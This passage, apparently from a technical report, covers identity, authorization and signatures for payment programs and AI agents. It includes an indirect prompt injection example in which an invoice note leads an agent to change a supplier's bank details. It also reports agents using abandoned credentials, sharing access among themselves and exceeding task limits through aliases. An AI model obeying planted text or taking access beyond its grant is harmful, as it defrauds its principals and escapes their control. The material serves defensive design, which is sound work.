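Spruce Systems (2026), an identity-software company with an interest in the matter, told NIST that every working agent must have a unique identifier, and that the environment in which the agent runs should receive the identity, much as SPIRE provides one to a program. This would work technically, but a company would learn less from the identity than it does from a payment program's. When SPIRE checks a payment program's file path and user ID, it identifies code that somebody has reviewed, whereas the same check on an agent identifies the software around the model. The agent may therefore behave differently after a change to its model, instructions or tools, yet keep the same identity. Kantara calls one form of this "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities grow but its level of trust and authorization does not change. A company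 can reduce the problem by recording the versions of the model, instructions and tools in the agent's registration and requiring a new registration when any of them changes, at least if the model's supplier announces its changes.

The model should also not have access to the credential. If the agent can read its own token, text planted in an invoice might trick it into copying the token into an e-mail. The software that carries out the agent's requests can instead hold the token and attach it to each request after the model has written it. The planted text may still cause a bad payment, but it can't make the agent reveal the token.

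An agent may also find credentials that nobody gave it. NIST warns that agents may use abandoned credentials to gain more access, and this has already happened. According to Biometric Update's article on Kantara, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information among themselves. An old key in a forgotten file was always a risk if an attacker got in, and now it is also a risk if the company's own agent finds it while trying to finish a task.

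### NIST's agent identity project

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues from February 2026 proposes a project to test how far existing identity standards can serve agents. Part of the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems with commercial products, the project would draw on these standards:

| Standard | Use for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data |
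| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that grant access |
| OpenID Connect | Adds information about who has logged in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Identify and authenticate a running agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Expresses detailed rules about access |

All but MCP come from work on people and classical programs, and MCP relies on OAuth for authorization. Booth and colleagues put the harder questions to the public. They ask what information an agent's identity must contain, and whether that information should be fixed or last only for one task. They also ask what would count as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to link its identity to the person who approves its actions. The project's initial scope excluded agents from untrusted outside sources.

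NIST received around 650 emailed replies to its paper, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, said at a conference that respondents disagreed about whether to develop the existing standards or replace them, with more in favor of developing them. NIST has also decided to cover consumers' agents as well as companies', which is harder because a shop can't control how its customers' agents identify themselves.

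On 27 October, NIST followed up with ten design principles in the post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and an investigator should be able to trace it to whoever launched the agent. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet fully meet all ten principles.

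In November 2026 the project was still collecting comments. NCCoE has published a summary of the replies and now accepts comments continuously, with no deadline. It plans demonstrations and finally a practice guide with working examples. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI", because an executive order in September changed the term for federal agencies.

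## Permissions and delegated authority

After the ledger has authenticated the payment program, it must still check what the program is allowed to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles that systems still apply to this check, and three of them matter most here.

The payment program's account can't approve invoices or add suppliers because of the principle of least privilege. *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) quotes the original passage on this principle, which justifies it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors and mentions improper use only afterward.

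Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses every request that no rule permits. If an administrator forgets a rule that the payment run needs, the run stops and someone soon reports the problem. If the system instead allows every request that no rule forbids, a forgotten rule might leave the supplier list open to every program, and nobody would report it because everything would still work.

The third principle is complete mediation. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on the 1975 paper, states it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A ledger that checks permissions only at login breaks this rule. If an administrator removes a permission at 02:10, the program can keep using it until the run ends. A token that expires after 15 minutes is a compromise, since the program may still be able to use a removed permission for up to 15 minutes.

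### Roles, attributes and a cloud policy decision

With role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "payment runner", and then gives the role to people or programs. An auditor can find out what a program can do by looking up its roles. But roles tend to gain permissions over time. If one payment program needs to read tax records, the easy solution is to add that permission to the role, and then every program with the role can read them.

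Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request by checking properties of the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. A rule might let a program read an invoice if both belong to the same country's branch and the time is between 01:00 and 04:00. One such rule can replace a separate role for each country. But it also makes it harder to work out who can read a given invoice, and anyone who can edit a program's "country" attribute can in effect grant that program access.

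Cloud platforms combine both methods. Suppose the company keeps its invoices in Amazon's cloud, in a storage area for finance. Leaving aside any policies attached to the files themselves, Amazon's system decides on a request from the payment program roughly as follows:

1. It starts from a refusal.
2. It collects the policies that apply and looks for an explicit deny. A single one ends the matter.
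3. It checks the program's permission boundary, which is a ceiling on what the program can ever do. The boundary grants nothing by itself.
4. It looks for a matching allow in the program's own policy. Without one, the initial refusal stands.

In this example, the program's own policy allows it to read everything in the finance area. An administrator has mistakenly left in a permission to create user accounts. The boundary covers reading, writing and deleting in the finance area. The company denies every program access to the payroll folder, which is inside the finance area.

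| Request | Explicit deny | Within the boundary | Allowed by own policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read October's invoices | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete October's invoices | No | Yes | No | Refused by default |
| Create a user account | No | No | Yes | Refused by the boundary |
| Read the payroll folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused by the explicit deny |

The last two rows show why the company needs more than allow rules. People keep adding allow rules over the years, and a boundary or deny rule still applies no matter what they add.

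The decision to allow or deny a request works the same way for an AI agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), recommends keeping this decision outside the agent. A gateway intercepts each request and refers it to a separate policy service, so a persuasive argument from the model has no effect on the answer. But the decision can be based only on what the gateway receives, which is an identity, an action and an object.

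### The compiler and the billing file

A program can pass every such check and still take an action that nobody with the authority to request it wanted. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
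2. Staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics on its use, in a file called STAT in the same directory.
3. To let the compiler write this file, they gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
4. The directory also held BILL, the file with the customers' billing information.
5. A customer who had learned this name entered BILL as the file for debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system saw the compiler's licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

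The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file.

The obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write any output file in SYSX, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. That would have protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and by then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

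Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file instead of typing its name. Names had caused the trouble because anyone can type one. A capability both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it, so a customer without one for BILL could not supply it, and the compiler would not need to check anything.

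Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, so he was not neutral. He also warned that systems that merely added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Most companies that adopted capabilities today would be in that position, because they already run on names and lists of permissions.

### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

Indirect prompt injection can turn an AI agent into the same kind of deputy. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the attacks open to an outsider, who can't interact with the agent directly.

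Suppose the company's agent is allowed to read invoices and change suppliers' bank details. An attacker sends an invoice with a note asking the reader to replace the bank details of supplier S204 before paying. The agent reads the note and sends the change to the ledger. The ledger authenticates the agent, confirms its permission to change bank details, and makes the change. The attacker had no such permission, just as the Tymshare customer had no right to write to BILL.

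*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that OAuth can work correctly even when text from an attacker leads an agent to use its permissions. OAuth confirms that a token is valid and has the right scopes (the permissions written into it), but it can't detect whether an attacker's text led the agent to use them.

Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare. The compiler's two uses of authority were in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. An agent has no such separation between its manager's request and the attacker's note, so it may follow the note using a capability it holds for a good reason. The simplest defence is to take away the capability, in this case changing bank details, so that the agent can't be tricked into using it.

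If the agent needs both abilities, the software around it can track where each value came from. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system called CaMeL that separates planning a task from processing data. An interpreter records which sources each value depends on and checks this against policy at each tool call. A rule could then block any bank details that came from an invoice.

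Such a rule has to specify what each source can be used to decide. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent is allowed to send a report to a partner's contact person. If a trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, using her name only fills in a detail of that permission. If a retrieved document contains a request to copy Bob, following it would widen the permission, and nobody has authorised the document to do that. Restricting the form of an answer doesn't help, because even a "yes" or "no" on whether a draft is approved for release can lead the agent to send confidential data out of the company.

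### Token exchange

In the examples so far, the agent has its own permissions. But an agent often works for a particular person, and the ledger needs that person's identity. The OAuth standard for this is token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693.

Suppose Maria Keller, a finance manager, asks an agent at two in the afternoon to pay supplier S204. The agent sends the company's authorization server two tokens, one that Maria received when she logged in and one that proves its own identity. It also states which service it wants to use and for what. If the server's policy lets this agent act for Maria, the server issues a new token. Decoded, the main part might read:

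```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "ledger",
  "sub": "maria.keller",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-7" },
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1793715300
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the server certifies with its signature. The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The "sub" claim, short for subject, names the user, and "act", short for actor, names the agent. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:15 UTC on 3 November 2026.

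This is delegation, because the token identifies the agent as acting for Maria. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token has Maria as its subject and no actor. The ledger then treats the agent as Maria, with the same results as when an agent borrows a manager's login. Impersonation is easier to introduce because older services need no changes. South wants delegation to replace it, but notes that the choice does not arise for agents that operate a web browser with a user's login, because they click the same buttons as the user and never present this kind of token.

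A delegated token helps only if the service reads the "act" claim. A ledger that checks only "sub" will record Maria's name and apply her rights.

### The intersection of rights

The safest rule is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. In set notation, effective authority is U ∩ A ∩ T, where U stands for the user's rights, A for the agent's and T for the scope of the task. For Maria's request it might look like this:

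| Action | Maria | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | All | All | S204 only | S204 only |
| Make payments | Up to €50,000 | Up to €20,000 | €8,000 in total to S204 | €8,000 in total to S204 |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read payroll records | No | Yes | No | No |

The agent can read payroll records because it also works for the personnel department. If the ledger checked only the agent's rights, Maria could get her colleagues' salaries by asking the agent, which would again be a confused deputy. The ledger prevents this by checking Maria's rights too. The task's scope limits what a planted instruction can do. A note in the invoice could still cause a wrong payment, but only to S204 and only up to €8,000.

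RFC 8693 provides a place for the two identities and the scope, but does not require the ledger to calculate an intersection. The company has to write that rule and define a scope more precise than "payments:create", which specifies neither the supplier nor the amount. Zhou and Zhang give a similar case, in which a user approves sending one summary to Alice. The system records this approval correctly, but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks that the credential is valid and would then deliver any message to anyone.

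Working out an agent's permissions gets harder when it serves several people at once, as in a group chat. If it may use only the rights they all share, one junior member with few rights can make it nearly useless. If it may use any member's rights, it may show the junior member information that only a director should see. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way.

### Granted, used and needed permissions

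A company can measure how far it is from least privilege by comparing the permissions an identity holds with those the cloud's log shows it used over a period such as the past 90 days. If the payment program holds 40 permissions and has used six, an administrator can remove most of the other 34 after checking whether rare tasks need any of them.

Few companies could do this by hand. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. They also cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A shared key is a poor basis for least privilege because somebody chose its permissions for a different purpose. These figures are second-hand, and Otsuka and colleagues use them to argue that current identity systems have collapsed, so they are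 better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

With classical automation, the permissions a program has used are a good guide to those it needs, because it will take the same steps next month. An agent's log is a less reliable guide, because the agent's next task may require a tool it has never used, and it may have used permissions that its past tasks did not require. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites research that found harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%, with realistic instructions and no attacker. An administrator who sets permissions from a log that includes such actions would authorize the agent to repeat them.

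Even with good data, least privilege is hard to apply to an agent, because the permissions a job requires depend on how the agent chooses to do it. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One plan processes approved records on the company's own computers, and the other retrieves a larger set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even though the first needs much less access.

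They therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*, let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and let *G* be the permissions already granted. The agent should look for a plan π in Π_q(g) that requires only permissions it already has, so that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific additional permission or offer a more modest result.

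This is sensible, but the agent may have to look at the records before it can tell which plans would work. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages, with limited access for exploring first and the rest once the agent has a plan. Plans can also be hard to rank. One may involve reading sensitive files and another sending ordinary files to an outside company, and no formula can determine which of these the agent's own company would mind more.

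### Task-scoped and run-time authorization

Several recent proposals replace standing permissions with ones that last for a single task or a single call. PORTICO, which Rashidi describes, issues a token for each subtask and revokes it as soon as the subtask ends. The agent in the payment example would lose access to the mailbox after finding the missing account number, so a planted instruction that it read later could not make it use the mailbox.

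The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. According to Rashidi, its developers reported that attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time without a strict policy and never with one. They assume that the attacker can't compromise the software that enforces the policy. The zero also depends heavily on the policy tested, because a strict enough policy stops every attack along with much of the useful work. Rashidi points out that all the mechanisms in his survey rely on an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in the policy itself.

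Checking each call separately can miss a limit that applies to the whole task. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent that may buy one item passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company gets two items. To prevent this, the system has to check and reserve the remaining quantity in a shared record, in one indivisible step, before either agent buys. An agent can also exceed the limit if it retries after a timeout with a different tool that doesn't check the same transaction key.

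An agent can also acquire new permissions while working. If it rents a computer from a cloud provider, that computer may have an identity with more rights than the agent has. Amazon already requires one permission to start a machine and another to attach a role to it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a general version of this rule. A broker would hold each new resource in quarantine, determine from the provider's records what it can do, and release it only if the result fits the task's limits, without ever showing the agent the actual credential.

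A budget alone isn't enough to limit an agent's authority. Zhu and Wang mention an agent that is allowed one free worker but uses four aliases to sign up for four, without spending anything. Another agent gets a refund for a purchase but keeps the credential that came with it.

Zhu and Wang, who work at a company called Accentrust, found that their rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with real containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to a request for an unauthorised start. Because they wrote the rules and also chose the cases, the tests mainly show that the design does what they intended. Zhu and Wang also assume that the provider's records are complete and that every relevant action goes through the broker, which is not true of a company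 with a forgotten cloud key in an old file.

### Chains of agents and the dispute over standards

South favours using existing standards to give agents delegated authority, at least for simple cases, rather than waiting for new ones. When an agent uses several tools inside one company while its user is present, OAuth 2.1 and a central login service already provide what is needed. Companies still need to agree on details, which they can do through profiles (fixed selections from a standard's many options) and a few extensions. WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, supported South's white paper, and the OpenID Foundation maintains some of the standards the paper recommends.

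Otsuka and colleagues consider the gaps structural. They describe OAuth as built for cases where a person consents at one moment and one client then calls one service. But Maria's agent might work for hours after she has gone home, and pass part of the job to a second agent, which calls on a third. They conclude that more engineering alone won't close these gaps and that basic research is needed.

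The two sides agree more than this suggests. South also says current methods fall short when agents work unattended, cross company boundaries or delegate to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues accept that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, and report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production. The assumption of a single consent is also the easier one to fix, because an existing extension, CIBA, can send an approval request to Maria's phone while the agent waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't answer such requests as fast as agents produce them, and South shares this concern.

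Delegation in several steps is the harder problem. Suppose Maria's agent asks an outside agent, `account-checker`, to verify the supplier's bank account. Token exchange can record this by placing one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "maria.keller",
"act": {
  "sub": "account-checker",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-7" }
}
```

The outer actor is making the request, and the inner actor passed the task to it. RFC 8693 requires services to base their decision only on the current actor and the token's main claims. Earlier actors are included for information, so an investigator can read the chain afterwards, but the standard does not require the service to check that each step was legitimate.

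Each step should also narrow the permissions, a rule called scope attenuation. Inside one company, the authorization server can enforce this whenever an agent exchanges a token. Between companies, one service may call a permission "payments:create" and another "transfer.write", and according to Otsuka and colleagues, they have no shared vocabulary for determining whether the second is narrower than the first. Otsuka and colleagues also criticise the Model Context Protocol, through which many agents reach their tools, because an agent that has authenticated to a server can use every tool there without a separate check, which violates the principle of complete mediation.

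Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to a token without contacting a server, and the agent that receives it can't remove them. This suits long chains of delegation but makes revocation difficult. If Maria withdraws her permission, copies further down the chain may keep working because nobody has told the services that accept them. South proposes limiting how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts, so that a token for three payments can't be used for a fourth even if the revocation arrives late. But every service then has to check a shared count, which brings back the central server these formats were meant to avoid.

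## Digital signatures and who is bound by a program's act

The payment program signs data to identify itself when it connects to the bank. It can use the same method to sign each payment order, which gives the bank evidence it can still show a court years later. The signature links the order to the company's key, but whether the company is bound by what its program did depends on contract law.

### How a signature works

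Suppose the program orders a payment of €8,000 to supplier S204:

1. The program runs the order through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing €8,000 to €80,000 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
2. The program computes a signature from the hash and its private key.
3. It sends the bank the order, the signature and its certificate.
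4. The bank computes the hash of the order it received.
5. Using the public key in the certificate, the bank checks that the signature fits this hash.
6. The bank checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that the authority has not revoked it.

In RSA, an older method that is still common, the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. The signature on a hash *h* is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. The bank checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*. With a toy key of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the signature on a hash of 4 is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the bank gets 16^3 mod 33 = 4. Anyone can work out *d* here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but nobody has a practical way to factor a real key's *n*, which has more than 600 digits.

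A valid signature proves that someone or something used the private key to sign exactly this content. It doesn't prove that anyone read the order, that the company intended the payment or that paying was sensible.

A signature also doesn't prove that an order is new. A thief can copy a signed order and send it again, so the order needs a transaction key inside it. The signature doesn't prove when the program signed, either. A thief who has stolen the signing key can backdate an order to before the theft. A timestamping service prevents this by signing the hash together with the current time.

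### Who can use the key

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that generates a private key and never releases it. The program sends the module a hash of an order and gets back a signature. An attacker who takes over the program can't copy the key, but can have the module sign fraudulent orders until somebody cuts off the program's access. The module can't check the amount because it receives only the hash. To enforce a limit, the company can send orders through a signing service that reads the whole order, refuses anything above €20,000 and computes the hash itself before passing it to the module.

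The bank can also require more than one signature for large payments, for example from any two of three managers. A payment can then go through while one manager is on holiday, and a single stolen key isn't enough to authorize one. In a variant called threshold signing, each manager's device holds a share of one key, and any two devices can produce a signature without assembling the whole key.

A second signature helps only if the second signer checks the order independently. If both managers read the order on a screen that an attacker controls, they may sign something other than what they see. Giving the second key to another AI agent that uses the same model is also weak protection, because text that misleads one agent may well mislead the other.

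### When a program's act binds its owner

The EU's eIDAS regulation distinguishes the electronic signature of a natural person from the electronic seal of a legal person, such as a company. The payment program can apply the company's seal with no employee present. If the seal is "qualified", which requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, courts presume that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct. The regulation leaves the validity of contracts to other laws, so a seal is evidence of who sent an offer but doesn't settle whether the offer binds the company.

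In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An "electronic agent" is any automated means that acts without a person's review, so an ordinary web shop qualifies. The official commentary treats such programs as tools of whoever uses them, though it also discusses the prospect of autonomous programs.

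The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL 2025). It expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner". Under Article 5, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who is bound by a system's actions. If they haven't agreed, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't disown the actions merely because the outcome was unexpected.

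UNCITRAL offers Article 8 to states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. None of this binds anyone until a state enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws.

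### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on unexpected trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own program kept up a steady supply of offers to buy and sell, and made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. On 13 April 2017 staff changed several passwords but forgot to update them in this program. It could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. Nobody received a warning, because the error notification was switched off.

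By the night of 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's software wrongly classed two customers as unable to cover their loans of Ether, a cryptocurrency, and bought Ether for them at the best available price. That price was from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering Ether at 10 Bitcoin each when the going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin in 13 trades for Ether worth roughly 12 Bitcoin. The exchange's software had not checked what the customers could afford, and sold about 3,000 Bitcoin on behalf of one customer who had about 13.5. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

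B2C2 chose its price deliberately. Its software calculated prices from other traders' orders and would have stopped working without them, so Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of the code, had programmed a fallback price. He first set it very high, then lowered it to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10.

Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a term and the other party actually knew about the mistake. The rules of equity may let a party cancel the contract if the other side only ought to have known, but they also require unconscionable conduct. Both rules were hard to apply because no human on either side knew about the trades when they took place.

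The majority looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so the judges could trace the trades back to what he had specified. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority accepted this and ruled that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. It added that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the trades.

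Critics of the trial judgment had objected that no programmer can know about a future mistake, so the rule would protect anyone who trades by algorithm. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that foreseeing the type of mistake is enough. It also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned up to the time of the contract. A firm that discovers a malfunction and leaves its program running to profit from it therefore can't rely on the programmer's ignorance.

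Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had given his own answer at 6:15 the next morning, when he e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought this knowledge came too late to matter and that the e-mail suggested Boonen had not planned to profit from a breakdown. Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had recognised at once as an error.

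The judges disagreed about what people accept when they let programs trade for them. The majority held that the parties had given up the chance to review each trade and could have agreed on a right to cancel. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the warning was not part of the contract, under which completed orders were irreversible. Mance answered that the law of mistake exists largely for situations that people failed to provide for. The majority's answer seems reasonable on an exchange, where one clause can cover every user, but it is harder to accept for two companies that have never dealt with each other.

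### Signed mandates for shopping agents

When an AI agent places an order, the seller needs evidence that a customer authorised it. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, and released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the customer is absent. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google keep its place in this market.

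Suppose Maria wants 20 office chairs for at most €3,000 and leaves the purchase to an agent. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the process would run as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy, and the payment mandate limits how much it may spend and from which account. Both contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
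2. Maria reads and signs the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run ordinary code without a language model.
3. The agent fills a basket at a shop, and the shop returns a signed copy of the contents and price.
4. The agent prepares two "closed" mandates for this basket. They include the hash of the shop's signed copy, and the agent signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, for instance Maria's bank. The provider checks the signatures and her spending limits, then issues a payment credential for this purchase.
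6. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the signatures, compares the hash with its own copy, and tests the basket against each of Maria's limits.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The agent receives receipts for the checkout and the payment.

AP2 requires deterministic code for all these checks because it treats the agent as a potential attacker. To protect Maria's privacy, AP2 also requires the shop to use a signature method with a random element. The payment mandate identifies the basket by its hash, and without the random element a bank could find out what she bought by hashing every likely basket and looking for a match. The random element makes the hash impractical to guess.

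If planted text gets the agent to try to buy a €5,000 laptop, the bank and the shop will both refuse. But the same text could lead it to buy 20 bad chairs for €2,999, and every signature would be valid. The agent drafts the limits itself, so if they are too loose and Maria signs without reading them, the later checks won't help her. The protocol also lets a trusted agent provider sign an open mandate in place of the user. The signature is then evidence of what the provider did, and only indirectly of what Maria wanted.

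Another risk is that an agent uses a mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, but a misled agent might ignore the rule and order chairs from two shops. Neither shop would know about the other, so the credential provider would have to keep a record and refuse the second payment.

If Maria disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what she and each company saw. AP2 leaves disputes to others, and the parties don't yet agree on who should pay. The interviewer in PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026) remarked that consumers expect protection whatever happens, while merchants want the agent's provider to be liable.

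Real use still appears small. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 26 sites have adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shopping standard that AP2 was designed to work with. Gaurang Shah, a Mastercard executive, told PYMNTS in September that consumers who try shopping agents were "definitely stopping at the recommendations". The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent buying a cup of coffee in a live transaction under Mastercard's similar system.

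### Whose knowledge counts when an agent trades

Suppose the company has an agent sell its old chairs for the best price it can get. A buyer's faulty program offers €25,000 for a chair worth €100, and the agent accepts. Under the majority's rule in Quoine, a court would consider what the programmer knew or intended, but several people could count as the programmer. The model's developer has never heard of these chairs, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions was thinking of ordinary offers. Neither knew that such an offer could come only from a mistake, and neither set out to exploit one, so the company would probably keep the money under this rule.

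That would be an odd result if the agent's working notes describe the offer as a probable typing error. B2C2's software could not recognise a mistake, but an agent may identify one and accept the offer anyway. If a salesperson had done this, a court could normally treat her knowledge as the company's. Under the majority's rule, only what people knew matters, so there is no obvious way to count the agent's notes.

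The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop further once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for systems that can give different outputs for the same input. Whether the programmer specified the response is a better test than determinism, because otherwise working backwards from a trade does not reveal what the programmer knew. A developer can make a language model give the same answer to the same offer by having it always choose the most probable text, but nobody will have decided what that answer should be.

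Parts of the majority's rule still apply to AI agents. If an employee instructs the agent to accept obvious overpayments without asking, her knowledge decides the case. The same may be true if the company's tests showed that the agent exploits other people's errors and the company used it anyway, since the rule covers types of mistake and knowledge gained after programming. Awkwardly, a company that tests its agent carefully may therefore know more, and so face more legal risk, than one that never tests.

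Mance's test avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the program reached its decision. Any reasonable seller would see that €25,000 for an old chair is an error. The test's result is less certain when a price is only 30% too high, or when goods have no market price. It could also leave a company unsure for some time whether its contracts will stand. The test still seems to suit agents better, at least for errors as obvious as the chair's price.

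Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law also does not depend on who programmed the system, but it may protect an agent's user less as people learn how agents behave. If Maria's agent orders 200 chairs instead of 20, her company has to show that it could not reasonably have expected this. The seller may answer that everyone knows agents make such mistakes. Her company would also have to show that the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect the order. A signed mandate would help show this, because a seller that has received a limit of 20 chairs can hardly claim it thought she wanted 200.

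## Software delivery pipelines

The company's controls on the payment program do little if the code that runs differs from the code that somebody reviewed. A CI/CD pipeline is meant to prevent this by making every change pass a series of gates.

### One change from commit to release

Suppose a developer, Jonas, changes the payment program so that it deducts 2% from invoices whose suppliers offer a discount for early payment. He saves the change as a commit, a recorded version of the code that has its own hash. He then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the commit into the main code. In a typical company, the change would pass these gates:

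| Gate | What goes in | What it checks | Who can override it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The changed files | Jonas's login and right to propose changes | A repository administrator | The commit, with author, time and hash |
| Automated tests | The changed code | Whether results match the expected ones | An administrator, who can merge despite a failure | A test report |
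| Review | The differences from the current code | Whether a second person accepts them | An administrator, unless the rule covers administrators too | The reviewer's name and comments |
| Isolated build | The approved commit and the outside packages it uses | Whether their hashes match the recorded ones | Anyone who can edit the build script | A build log and provenance |
| Signing | The finished package's hash | Whether the request comes from the release job | Whoever runs the signing service | A signature and a log entry |
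| Staged release | The signed package | Its signature and provenance | The engineer on duty, in an emergency | A list of machines and versions |
| Health check | Measurements from the old and new versions | Whether errors stay within limits set beforehand | The engineer on duty | The measurements and the decision |
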